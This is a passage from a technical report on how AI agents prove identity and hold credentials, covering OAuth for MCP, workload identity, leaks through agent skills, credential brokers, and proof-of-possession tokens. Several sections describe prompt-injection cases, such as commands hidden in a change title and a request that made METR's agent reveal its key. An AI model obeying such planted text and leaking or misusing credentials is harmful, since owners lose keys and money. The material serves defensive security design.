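PKCE shows that the same program started the flow and redeemed the code, but it doesn't identify that program. An impostor can start its own flow with its own verifier. PKCE's protection ends once the authorization server issues the token, which in the basic MCP flow is an ordinary bearer token.

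The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to name the MCP server they want a token for, using the "resource" parameter in both the browser request and the token request. The authorization server can then restrict the token's audience to that MCP server. Clients must send the parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it, but the restriction works only with those that do.

The authorization server may add a refresh token. If the client can't authenticate itself, the server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it.

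If the agent later needs a permission that its token lacks, such as one to issue refunds, the MCP server returns a 403 naming the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers its earlier scopes and the new one. This avoids asking the owner for every permission at the start, but an agent's permissions tend to accumulate because nothing in this step removes scopes it has stopped using.

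Of the routes described so far, OAuth gives the payment company the best evidence that the owner granted the agent access, but she consents before the agent has chosen any payments.

### An agent that acts for itself

Some agents have no user to ask. Suppose the studio runs one every night to check for missing receipts in the document store. It can use OAuth's client credentials grant, in which the client obtains a token in its own name:

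```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.documents.example
Authorization: Basic c3R1ZGlvLW5pZ2h0bHk6czNjcjN0
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=client_credentials&scope=files:read
```

The third line contains the client's encoded name and secret. Hardt's core specification restricts this grant to clients that can keep a secret, which excludes most programs on users' own devices. The client normally gets no refresh token because it can repeat the request.

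The approval comes from whoever registered the client and decided which scopes it could have. That suits the receipt check, which is the studio's own business, but it suits a shared assistant much less. If ten employees give instructions to one agent that uses this grant, all their requests reach the document store under the same client identity. The store can't identify the employee behind each request or apply that person's permissions, so the agent may fetch a file for someone who isn't allowed to open it.

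The document store receives only short-lived tokens, which is an improvement on a fixed key. But the client secret is usually a fixed string that somebody has to deliver to the agent and replace from time to time.

### Workload identity

Workload identity removes the need to deliver that secret. A workload is a running instance of software with a specific purpose, and the platform it runs on can observe facts about it that a distant service can't. The best-established system is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which gives each workload an identifier such as "spiffe://studio.example/agents/receipts". The WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force is standardising the same model. According to API Evangelist, the group's work concerns the software that makes a call rather than the user behind it, and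 none of its documents had yet become a published standard.

An agent gets such a credential in four steps:

1. The operator writes rules about which programs may receive which identifiers. A rule might require an approved copy of the receipt agent running in the studio's own cloud account.
2. When the agent starts, a component of the platform collects evidence about it, such as where it is running, how it is configured and whether its software is intact.
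3. If the evidence satisfies the rules, the component issues a credential with the identifier and an expiry time.
4. Before the credential expires, the component issues a new one, and it can repeat the checks first.

With workload identity, the platform issues the agent a short-lived credential, so nobody has to copy a secret into a settings file. If the agent starts running somewhere it shouldn't, the platform can refuse to renew the credential, and the old one soon expires. The credential can be a certificate tied to a private key, which the agent uses to prove its identity when it connects. SPIFFE, a workload identity standard, also has a token format that works as a bearer credential, meaning anyone who copies the token can use it, so workload identity doesn't always protect against copying.

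An outside service that doesn't recognise the platform's credentials may still require an API key or an OAuth token. The agent may be able to exchange its workload credential for one that the service accepts.

Platforms that run agents for many customers also need to tell the agents apart. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual IETF draft by an Anthropic employee, proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier that the platform never reassigns. The platform signs a statement about the agent on behalf of the customer, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. The authorization server needs to establish trust in that customer's issuer only once, rather than register every agent. If platforms adopted this, thousands of agents would no longer have to share one identity, though two instances of the same agent might still share one.

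### The IETF draft and its case against API keys

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, builds on workload identity. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. The fourth and latest version under that title is dated 6 July 2026. The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft, and by 9 September the IETF listed a successor, "draft-ietf-wimse-aims", in its place. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but doesn't make it a standard.

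IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records an approach that treats an agent as a workload. The case for it includes the line "AI is software - we are not starting from scratch". The approach combines existing standards to identify the agent, authenticate it and control its access, and proposes no new protocol.

The draft's reasons for calling static API keys an antipattern concern binding to the holder, identity, lifetime and replacement. The alternatives answer them to different degrees:

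- An ordinary OAuth access token is no more bound to its holder than a key is, so switching from keys to OAuth doesn't by itself answer that objection. A workload certificate does.
- An OAuth token can name the user and the client, while a workload credential names the running program.
- The draft requires agent credentials to have an explicit expiry time and recommends a short life.
- Automatic renewal means that nobody has to find and update every copy of a credential by hand.

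The objections about lifetime and replacement are the easiest to address, and doing so reduces the damage from a leak. The objection about identity matters more for deciding whether a request is legitimate. Even the draft's preferred credential identifies only the program, so an agent acting for a user also needs authority delegated by that user.

### How common static keys still are

The available counts concern MCP servers and measure two different connections, one from the agent to the server and the other from the server to the service behind it, such as a code repository or a mail account.

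*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined the credentials that MCP servers use to connect to the services behind them. It collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and used a language model to classify their README files. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells protection for such credentials. About 53% of the servers relied on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials whose type the model couldn't determine. Excluding those, about 86% of the servers that needed credentials used static ones. Among servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

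These figures are rough. A README explains how to set up a program and can omit other options in the code. Skverer acknowledges that the model did poorly on some of the questions and that popular repositories were over-represented in the sample. About 30% of the repositories also did not contain a real MCP server, which leaves roughly 3,700 servers rather than the 5,200 in the headline. Even so, modest classification errors could not explain the gap between 53% and 8.5%.

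For the connection from the agent, Zhou and colleagues counted servers in operation. They searched two internet-wide indexes of connected devices, FOFA and Shodan, and found 28,715 candidates. They then sent each an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. A manual check of 100 found one mistake. The servers divided as follows:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
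| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Static credentials and OAuth were almost equally common among servers that required a credential. Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), a smaller audit, examined 414 servers on the internet and reported that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger count. Most of the 414 were open or used static bearer tokens. Some of the tokens documented in the audit's vulnerability reports were empty or easy to guess.

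### Why developers keep using keys

Trail of Bits points out that many tools have to ask for an API key because the service behind them doesn't support OAuth. A tool's developer can't fix that, however carefully the MCP server handles its own logins.

Keys are also much less work than OAuth. A researcher with one script and one account needs no consent page, because she is both the user and the developer. Zhou and colleagues observe that static credentials are common where a server has a single user or somebody sets it up by hand. OAuth becomes useful when many people connect their own accounts, but then the server has to keep each user's tokens separate.

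Skverer recalls that almost all of the first sample MCP servers used long-lived access tokens or plain passwords, and developers copied the samples. The official examples have since improved, but thousands of servers had already followed the old pattern.

Developers who wanted to use OAuth had to keep up with changing rules. The specification's March 2025 revision introduced OAuth, the June revision changed how clients find the authorization server, and the November revision made metadata documents the preferred form of identification. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these frequent changes may help explain the uneven security they found. That problem should ease as the specification settles, but a tool for a service that accepts only API keys will still need a key.

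## Where an agent's credentials are kept, and whether the model can read them

The studio's payment key is in a settings file because the agent's program has to send it to the payment company. The model doesn't need the key to write a payment request, but it may be able to get hold of it anyway, depending on what else the program lets it do. A key can be in one of three conditions:

| Condition | Where the studio's key might be | What a misled model could do |
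|---|---|---|
| Readable: the key is in the model's context | In a message the owner pasted, or in something a tool printed | Repeat the key in a reply or pass it to any tool |
| Reachable: the model can't see the key but can run code that can | In an environment variable on a machine where the agent runs shell commands | Print the key, or send it elsewhere without reading it |
| Request-only: the model can only ask another component to use the key | In a separate program that adds it to payment requests | Ask for payments that the owner doesn't want |

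The key's condition depends on all of the agent's tools together. While the studio's agent has only its payment and filing tools, the payment key is request-only. If the owner adds a tool for running shell commands so that the agent can rename old invoices, the key becomes reachable, even though the settings file hasn't changed. One command that displays the file would then make the key readable. This can't be reversed, because the program may have copied the context to several other places by the time anyone notices, so the owner has to replace the key.

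A key that an agent can reach can become public through the agent's output. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how a security researcher named Guan exposed credentials through Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed changes to software. Guan did not need access to the machine that held the keys. He put instructions in the title of a proposed change. The agent ran the commands in the title and included their output, with credentials, in its response, which appeared as a comment that anyone could read.

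### How a debug message exposes a key

A key is often readable without any attack on the agent. Many agents use skills, which are packages of instructions for the model and scripts for it to run. The scripts usually run on the user's machine with the same access as the agent's program, including its environment variables and configuration files. This is another case of ambient authority, since nobody grants a skill each credential separately.

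A developer who is testing a script will often have it print a value to check that a login worked. When the developer runs it by hand, the output appears in a terminal window and goes no further. When an agent runs it, the output goes to the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found an example in a skill for Google Workspace:

1. The script logs in and receives an access token and a refresh token.
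2. A logging line prints both tokens.
3. The agent's program captures everything the script prints and adds it to the context as the tool's result.
4. The program sends the context to the model in the next round, and normally in later rounds too.
5. Somebody asks the agent to show the tokens in the output, or hides that request in a document the agent reads.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in a sandbox by planting such a request. The refresh token makes the leak worse because it usually outlasts the access token.

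Once a token is in the model's context, it can be copied to many other places. If another company hosts the model, the token goes to that company's servers with the rest of the context. The agent's program may write the conversation to a log, and a monitoring service may keep another copy. The agent may save the token in its long-term memory, where other agents can find it if they share that memory. The model can also put it in an email, a code comment or a search query, or submit it to a false login page. Deleting the logging line prevents the next leak but doesn't remove any of these copies.

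### Credential leaks in agent skills

To find out how common such leaks are, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a skill marketplace, on 12 February 2026. It listed 170,226 skills, from which they drew a stratified random sample of 10%. They then narrowed the sample in stages:

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 17,022 |
| Instructions or code mention credentials | 8,679 |
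| Closer analysis finds a possible leak | 3,156 |
| Suspicious behaviour in the sandbox | 1,427 |
| Three reviewers confirm a leak | 520 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran each skill in the sandbox with fake keys that contained a marker unique to that skill. The researchers placed the keys in environment variables, configuration files and the arguments that the skill's documentation called for. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing a hostile instruction, such as a web page telling the agent to output its API key. A skill went on to review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run.

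Sending a key somewhere isn't necessarily a leak, since a weather skill has to send its key to the weather service. The reviewers therefore compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation and cleared 907 skills. Of the other 520, which make up 3.1% of the sample, they judged 437 careless and 83 malicious.

Chen and colleagues attribute 73.5% of vulnerabilities to debug logging. That figure covers only the careless skills, where 1,007 of the 1,371 problems were of this kind. Those 1,007 are about 59% of all 1,708 problems when the 337 in malicious skills are included. The category also includes credentials in API responses, so it is slightly wider than debug logging. It is still clearly the most common mistake, since 352 of the 437 careless skills had at least one such problem.

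Their other headline figure is that 89.6% of leaked credentials are immediately exploitable, but the percentage counts skills rather than credentials, since 466 of the 520 affected skills exposed a credential while running. The keys in the sandbox were fakes, so the tests show that a key would have escaped, not that a service would have accepted it. Chen and colleagues also write that these leaks happen during normal execution. But 237 of the 520 skills behaved properly on ordinary tasks and leaked when the researchers added hostile text, so at most 283 leaked consistently without it. "Normal execution" must therefore include ordinary tasks on hostile material. That reasonably describes an agent that reads the web, but a reader of the abstract could easily think no attacker was involved.

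The remaining 54 skills had secrets written into their published files, where anyone could read them. In all, 107 skills contained such secrets, and about 72% of these cases showed signs of an AI coding assistant in the project's history. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants spread the practice, but the figure may only reflect how many developers now use assistants, and there is no corresponding share for skills that don't leak to compare it with. After developers removed the secrets from their own repositories, the same secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies, so the owner has to revoke the key at the service.

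The 3.1% figure is probably too low, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and couldn't follow a secret from one variable to another, and the sandbox stopped each run after two minutes. The study also covers only one marketplace and one agent program, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But a secret that a script prints should reach the model's context in any agent program that passes the script's output to the model.

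Chen and colleagues recommend that agent programs remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model receives it. This would probably catch the Google tokens, but a filter can miss a key in an unfamiliar format or in an encoding that disguises it. It would also not stop one of the malicious skills, which was presented as a weather forecast tool, because its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker without the key having to enter the model's context. Chen and colleagues also recommend giving the model and the skills separate memory and network access. This deals with more of the problem because it can put the credential file out of the script's reach.

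### The theft of METR's key

In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key by asking an agent for it (METR, 2026). The key belonged to METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and it gave access to models that were already public. One of METR's researchers had been running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the application on the internet, behind a Google login. A fault in the application's code, most of which an AI had written, silently turned the login off, so anyone could use the agents for several days.

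METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After finding the server, the attacker prompted an agent to reveal its key and installed their own login key so they could return. Over the next three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed:

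- Its evaluations use huge amounts of computing, and its staff were used to odd error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious.
- Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding those limits.
- It wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and at the time it had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The developer's service was even less able to notice, because it received a valid key from a customer that often made large and irregular demands. A light user may spot unexplained activity sooner. In OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers*, Grant De Swardt, a consultant in East Sussex, saw the usage on his Claude subscription climbing on a day when he hadn't worked. He disabled everything he had connected to it, but usage still rose from 45% to 55% of his allowance, and he couldn't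 find out what was using it. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong but didn't give him the itemised list he asked for.

METR does not say whether the key was in the model's context or the agent looked it up on the server. Hiding the key from the model would have blocked the request the attacker made. But the attacker could also log in to the server, and might well have found the key there without the agent's help. The key had to be on a different machine to be safe from this attacker.

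METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines, and researchers must now go through a security review before putting an application online. It has also added spending alerts where possible, set up monitoring for unusual key use, and made its credentials expire sooner.

### Credential brokers

Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the model "MUST NOT have access to an agent's credentials" or to any that its tools and services need. Otherwise the model could use or expose them, or an attacker could trick it into disclosing them through prompt injection. Read strictly, this rules out a program that keeps the key out of the model's context but gives the model a shell on the same machine, because the model could still reach the key.

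A credential broker is one way to follow the rule. It is a component that keeps the secret and adds it to approved requests, so that the model never sees it. If the studio used one, a payment would go like this:

1. The owner stores the payment key in the broker under a name, such as "studio-payments". The agent receives only this name, called a handle.
2. The model asks for a payment, and the agent's program writes the request with the handle where the key would normally go:

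```http
POST /v1/payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer handle:studio-payments
Content-Type: application/json

{"payee": "Northgate Print Ltd", "amount": "1840.00",
 "currency": "GBP", "reference": "INV-2071"}
```

3. The broker checks the request against the owner's policy. The policy might allow this handle only for payments at this address, and only up to £2,000.
4. If the request passes, the broker replaces the handle with the real key and sends the request to the payment company over an encrypted connection.
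5. The broker returns the company's response to the agent, after removing any copy of the key from it.

An attacker who persuades this agent to print everything it knows gets the name "studio-payments", which the payment company would reject.

The broker has to run where the agent's code can't read the broker's files or memory, or that code could still get the key. The broker also has to check each request's destination, because otherwise a misled agent could address a request to a stranger's server and the broker would send the key there. Finally, it has to identify the caller. If the agent identifies itself with a fixed string, that string is another bearer credential, but a less dangerous one, because it works only at the broker and the owner can have the broker accept it only from the agent's machine.

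### A worked design: the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe the usual arrangement as "authorization by exposure", in which the user gives an agent a reusable secret to let it do one thing. Under their alternative, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, the user approves a particular operation while a custodian, a kind of broker, keeps the secret. They treat everything the model's output can steer as untrusted, including the tools and the agent's memory, and the custodian must stay outside all of it.

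For the invoice, the protocol would work as follows:

1. **Setup.** The owner registers a passkey with the custodian. A passkey is a credential that her phone protects and uses only after she unlocks it. The custodian stores the payment key in encrypted form. Decrypting it takes an unlocking key that only her passkey can produce.
2. **Proposal.** The agent writes its usual request with a handle in it. Software outside the agent turns the request into a description in a fixed format, *o*, which records the payee, the amount, an expiry time and how many times the custodian may act on it. The custodian issues a random value, *r*, which works once and expires within minutes.
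3. **Approval.** The phone displays *o*. If the owner approves, the phone signs the value β below and produces the unlocking key. It sends both to the custodian through a channel that the agent can't read.
4. **Checking.** The custodian confirms that nobody has used *r* and that *o* has not expired. It calculates β again from the description it received and verifies the signature.
5. **Use.** The custodian decrypts the payment key, sends the payment and gives the agent only the result.

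The value that the phone signs is:

```text
β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))
```

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and the label is fixed text that marks what the signature is for. Suppose somebody changes the payee to Calder Paper after the owner approves £1,840 for Northgate Print. The new description has a different hash, so the custodian calculates a different β, and the signature doesn't match. Resending the original approval also fails, because the custodian has already used up *r*.

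Yu and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a compromised agent can't learn the secret or cause an operation that the user didn't authorise. The proof also depends on conditions that cryptography can't guarantee. The description has to contain everything that affects the payment, and the phone has to display it faithfully. If the description left out the currency, the user could approve 1,840 pounds and the agent could spend 1,840 of something else. The payment key is also exposed in plain form in the custodian's working memory during use, a problem that Yu and colleagues leave to specially protected hardware.

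In a test of the design, a request through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used software in place of the passkey, so the custodian's time leaves out how long a person needs to pick up a phone and read the screen. That delay is the design's main drawback, and the owner of an agent that makes hundreds of requests a day would lose patience with approving them.

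Yu and colleagues therefore allow standing grants, which let the agent repeat a type of operation until the grant expires. They suggest using these grants for low-risk jobs, such as reading an inbox, and for the agent's frequent calls to its model provider. A standing grant still hides the secret, but the owner no longer sees each request. The custodian must also keep the unlocking key for as long as the grant lasts, which gives an intruder more time to take it.

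Yu and colleagues compared their design with four existing secret managers and proxies. They rated two of them, Aegis and IronClaw, as fully protecting the secret from a compromised agent, but said that none of the four ties the user's approval to a specific operation. Their own protocol did best, which is unsurprising because they worked from public documentation and wrote the definitions themselves.

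### Misuse through a broker

A broker keeps a key secret but doesn't stop an agent from misusing it. The agent that read a web page and decided to pay Calder £950 writes a normal payment request with the right handle. The amount is below the £2,000 limit and the address is correct, so the broker adds the key and the payment goes through. Yu and colleagues treat which operations an agent proposes as a separate problem for monitors and other controls. If the owner had no standing grant, their protocol would show her the payment, but she might still approve it because the studio does buy paper from Calder.

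A service's response can also contain secrets. Some services let a customer create new API keys through the API itself. If the broker's policy allows that request, the broker passes the new key to the agent because it looks like any other result. Similarly, an agent that can read email might ask a website to reset a password and then open the message with the link. Yu and colleagues warn that a service's response may increase the agent's authority. The policy therefore has to cover what the agent may receive as well as send.

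The payment company receives the same key in the same header whether or not the agent uses a broker. Under the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, the custodian has a signed record that the owner approved this payment, but the company never sees it, because the protocol works with existing services without changing them. Only the owner has better reason to believe that her own agent sent the request.

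### The OpenCode breach

A thief who breaks into a broker that serves many people may get all their keys. OpenCode, which makes a widely used open-source coding agent, runs one such broker. It is an online service called Console, through which teams share access to AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), Console stores each team's API keys and uses them to make requests for the members, who don't see the keys.

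Attackers broke into Console on 16 October 2026. The next day, OpenCode told affected users that someone had entered an old system the company was shutting down and might have obtained the keys saved there. It said 1.4% of Console users were affected. The company hasn't said how many people that is, and the number can't be calculated from its chief executive's figure of 13 million monthly users, which covers OpenCode as a whole.

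Thieves evidently used some of the keys. Global Security Mag (2026) reports unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000 per user. According to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised, while OpenAI worked with OpenCode to return the credits used in the attack. OpenCode called the incident a "distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk, typically to train another model. Some experts doubted this, because nobody had shown that the thieves had used the keys that way.

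The breach didn't affect people who used only OpenCode's program on their own computers, because their keys never reach the company. In this case, a key was safer in a local settings file than in a shared broker. The skills study shows that a local script can still easily leak keys from a settings file. But a local leak usually exposes one person's keys, while a breach at a broker can expose every customer's.

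Encryption could have limited the damage, depending on how the attackers got in. In Yu and colleagues' design, a thief who copies the custodian's stored data can't decrypt it without a user's passkey, but one who controls the running system could still take secrets as the custodian uses them. According to Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026), OpenCode has not explained how the attackers got in or how it stored the keys, so we can't tell whether such a design would have helped.

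OAuth tokens carry the same risk when one company holds them for many users. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach that began at Context.ai, an AI tool. Trend Micro traces the attack through the OAuth connections between the companies. Inside Vercel, the intruder could read some credentials in environment variables because Vercel had not encrypted the variables it classed as non-sensitive.

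After the OpenCode breach, the security firm Safeguard advised users to replace every key they had ever stored in Console, including keys their teammates had added. A stolen copy works until the provider revokes it, even if the user deletes the key from Console. Safeguard also recommended a separate key for each project, with a spending limit set at the provider. That limit would apply to anyone using the key, including a thief who bypassed the broker.

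## Tying a credential to the software that presents it

Thieves could use the keys they took from OpenCode because an API key works from any machine. With proof of possession, by contrast, the authorization server ties a token to a cryptographic key that the agent's program holds, and the program signs each request with that key. The service refuses the token if a request has no matching signature. This gives the service some evidence for claim 2, that the presenter is the party that received the credential.

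### How DPoP works

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), an IETF standard published as RFC 9449, defines a way to tie an OAuth token to the program that presents it. The program has a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, which anyone can check with the public key.

The studio's agent would get a key-bound token in three steps:

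1. The agent's program generates a key pair.
2. It sends its usual token request to the authorization server, along with a signed statement called a DPoP proof, which contains the public key.
3. The authorization server verifies the signature and issues the token. It records the key's thumbprint, a hash of the public key, either inside the token or in the answer it gives when a service looks the token up.

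If the payment service looked up this token, it might receive the following fields. The long strings here and below are samples from the standard.

```json
{"client_id": "studio-agent",
 "sub": "studio-owner",
 "aud": "https://api.payments.example",
 "scope": "payments:create",
 "exp": 1791385200,
 "cnf": {"jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"}}
```

The last line is new and contains the thumbprint. For each payment the program then writes a fresh proof, which it sends in a separate header beside the token. Decoded, with the public key shortened, the proof looks like this:

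```json
{"typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256",
 "jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "l8tFrhx-...", "y": "9VE4jf_O..."}}

{"jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
 "htm": "POST",
 "htu": "https://api.payments.example/v1/payments",
 "iat": 1791383400,
 "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo"}
```

The "htm" and "htu" fields give the request's method and address, "iat" gives the time of signing, and "jti" is an identifier that the program never reuses. The "ath" field is a hash of the access token. When one program holds tokens for two users under the same key, this hash prevents anyone from using a proof made for one user's token with the other's.

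Fett and colleagues list twelve checks, which a service may perform in any order. Condensed, but in the order of the standard, they are:

1. The request has exactly one proof, and the proof is well formed and complete.
2. Its type is "dpop+jwt", and its signature algorithm is one the service accepts.
3. The signature verifies with the public key in the proof, and the proof contains no private key.
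4. The method and address match those of the request.
5. If the service has given the client a random value, called a nonce, the proof includes it.
6. The proof is recent.
7. The token hash matches the token in the request.
8. The thumbprint of the proof's public key matches the one recorded for the token.

The service must also check the token's validity, expiry, scope and audience as before.

### A copied token is refused

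Suppose the thief who owns Calder Paper finds this token in a leaked log file half an hour before it expires. He first sends it as an ordinary bearer token. A service that supports both bearer and bound tokens must refuse it, because the token's record contains a thumbprint.

He then generates his own key pair and signs a proof for a £950 payment to himself. The method, address, time and token hash are correct, and the signature verifies with the public key he included. His request passes the first seven checks. At the eighth, the service calculates the thumbprint of his public key and finds that it doesn't match the one in the token's record. It returns a 401 error and can add that the token isn't tied to the key he used.

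If he puts the studio's public key in his proof, the request fails at the third check because he can't produce a signature that verifies with that key.

### Replays and unsigned payments

The thief would have a better chance if the log also contained one of the agent's proofs, because he could send the token and the proof together to the same address. Fett and colleagues therefore tell services to accept a proof only briefly, preferably for seconds or minutes. A service can also remember each proof's identifier and reject any repeat. That works very well on one machine, but a large service may spread requests over many machines that don't share a list of used identifiers.

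Someone with access to the key can also make proofs in advance. In the standard's example, a bank employee signs proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then copies them to another machine to bypass the bank's audit controls. The service can prevent this by requiring proofs to include an unpredictable nonce. Without one, a proof may show only that somebody once had access to the key.

The payee and the amount are in the body of the request, which the proof doesn't cover. Encryption normally protects the body on its way to the service. But if the studio's traffic passes through a proxy that decrypts it, someone who controls the proxy could replace Northgate Print with Calder Paper, and the proof would still be valid. An attacker could change even more in a request to an MCP server, which typically receives all its tool calls at one address, with the tool's name in the body. A proof made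 for reading past payments could then be sent with a request to make a new one. The standard lets developers add more of the request to the proof, but doesn't require it.

### Mutual TLS

In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, ordinarily only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and proves during connection setup that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) defines how to tie a token to that certificate. The token's record contains a hash of the certificate, which the service checks against the certificate on the connection. If they don't match, the service rejects the request with a 401 error.

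The service doesn't need to know who issued the certificate. The client can issue its own, because the certificate only has to show that the client holds a key. Since the proof is part of setting up the connection, a log file contains no proof that a thief could resend. The connection also protects the request body.

That protection extends only to the end of the client's connection, which in many services is a proxy or load balancer that opens another connection to the application behind it. The application then has to learn about the certificate from the proxy, and Campbell and colleagues' standard does not cover how to transfer that information securely. Mutual TLS is also awkward in browsers, which tend to interrupt the user with a list of certificates to choose from. And a token stops working when the client changes its certificate, so an agent whose platform renews its certificate every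 hour also needs new tokens every hour.

### WIMSE proof tokens

*WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), from the IETF's group on workload identity, defines a certificate for the connection and an identity token for the request itself. The token ties a workload's identifier to a public key. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies the signed proof that must accompany the token.

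This proof resembles DPoP's. It contains the intended audience (normally the address the request is sent to), an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. The service first validates the identity token, then uses the public key inside it to check the proof. If the request also includes a token with information about the user, the proof must contain that token's hash, so that nobody can substitute another user's token. The service must not base its decision on an extra token that the proof doesn't cover.

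WIMSE gives a service more information about the caller than DPoP does, because the platform that issues the identity token attests to the link between the key and a named workload. With DPoP, a client can choose a key that is new to the authorization server.

Replay remains possible. Campbell and Schwenkschuster recommend checking for reused identifiers but don't require it, and they warn that a check may fail if an attacker can influence which of several machines receives the message. They also acknowledge that an intermediary can capture both tokens, or alter the large parts of the request that the proof doesn't protect. For the problem of altered requests, Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent signs a digest of the body along with the method and path.

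| Method | Works through a proxy that ends the connection | Can someone resend a captured request? | Protects the payee and amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | Yes | Briefly, unless the service tracks identifiers | No |
| Mutual TLS | Only if the proxy passes on the certificate securely | Not from a log | Up to the proxy |
| WIMSE proof token | Yes | Briefly, unless the service tracks identifiers | No |
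| WIMSE with HTTP message signatures | Yes | Possibly, so the service needs further checks | Yes |

### What attestation adds

A signature shows that the sender could use a key, but not what kind of software the sender is. If an impostor program on the owner's computer obtains its own token, the authorization server ties that token to the impostor's key, and every later check succeeds.

In an individual IETF draft, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, Sweeney (2026) proposes that each agent generate a new key pair for every session. A server must not reject an agent just because its key is new, though it may require the user to approve particular agents or operators first. The agent can state its model, its operator and a checksum of itself. Because the agent reports these details itself, a dishonest program could copy them from an honest one.

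Attestation is evidence from another source about which software holds the key. It can come from the checks the platform runs before it issues a workload credential, or from a security chip that reports a hash of the software the machine loaded. Kasselman and colleagues call evaluating this evidence "posture assessment" and place it before a credential is issued or renewed. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier it contains and how long it lasts. They suggest that one signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier agent may need several independent signals. They don't prescribe a particular mechanism.

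If the studio restricted payment credentials to an approved copy of the agent in its own cloud account, a thief who copied the agent's settings to his own server would not qualify, nor would an altered version of the agent.

The evidence describes the agent only at the time of the check. An intruder who alters the running program an hour later may keep a working credential until renewal. The evidence also leaves out most of what shapes an agent's choices, such as the web pages it will read. If another company hosts the model, that company could change it without changing the studio's software.

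### What still passes every check

Suppose the payment agent holds its key in a security chip, has passed attestation and signs every request. It then reads the web page about invoice CP-310 and decides to pay Calder. The program builds and signs the request as usual. The signature is genuine, so claim 2 is true, but the owner doesn't want the payment.

An attacker doesn't need to take the private key if he can get the agent's program to use it. Fett and colleagues accept that an attacker who runs code inside the client can create valid proofs for as long as the client is online, even when the key can't leave its hardware. He can attach those proofs to requests from his own device. He may also be able to start a new authorization that needs no action from the user and tie the resulting token to his own key. That token would still work after the client goes offline.

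An agent with a shell can create the same vulnerability. Suppose a signing program on the agent's machine signs whatever another local program sends it. If the studio's stock agent runs on the same machine, it could call the signing program even though it has no access to payments. Hardware storage would stop the stock agent from copying the key, but the signing program must also check what each request contains and which process sent it.

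In METR's case, locking the key in hardware could have prevented the attacker from copying it off the server. But the attacker had installed a way to log back in to the server and could have kept requesting signatures there. The attack would still have been easier to stop, because shutting down the server would also have cut off the attacker.

If an operator saves a machine image containing an agent's private key and starts it twice, both copies produce valid signatures. The service can't tell them apart, or tell either from a third copy that a thief started elsewhere. Campbell and Schwenkschuster require a separate key for each workload identifier and recommend one for each identity token. Sweeney proposes generating the key after the program starts, so that it isn't copied with the image. Attestation doesn't necessarily distinguish the copies, though, because two identical programs on the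 same approved platform may both qualify for the same identifier.

### Are short lifetimes enough?

Some developers reasonably prefer making tokens expire quickly to managing keys and signatures. A token that expires after five minutes is useless to someone who finds it in last month's log, and Kasselman and colleagues regard short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Short-lived tokens also work with services that don't support proof of possession.

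How much it helps depends on how fast a thief can act:

```text
requests before expiry = token lifetime × number of senders / time per request
```

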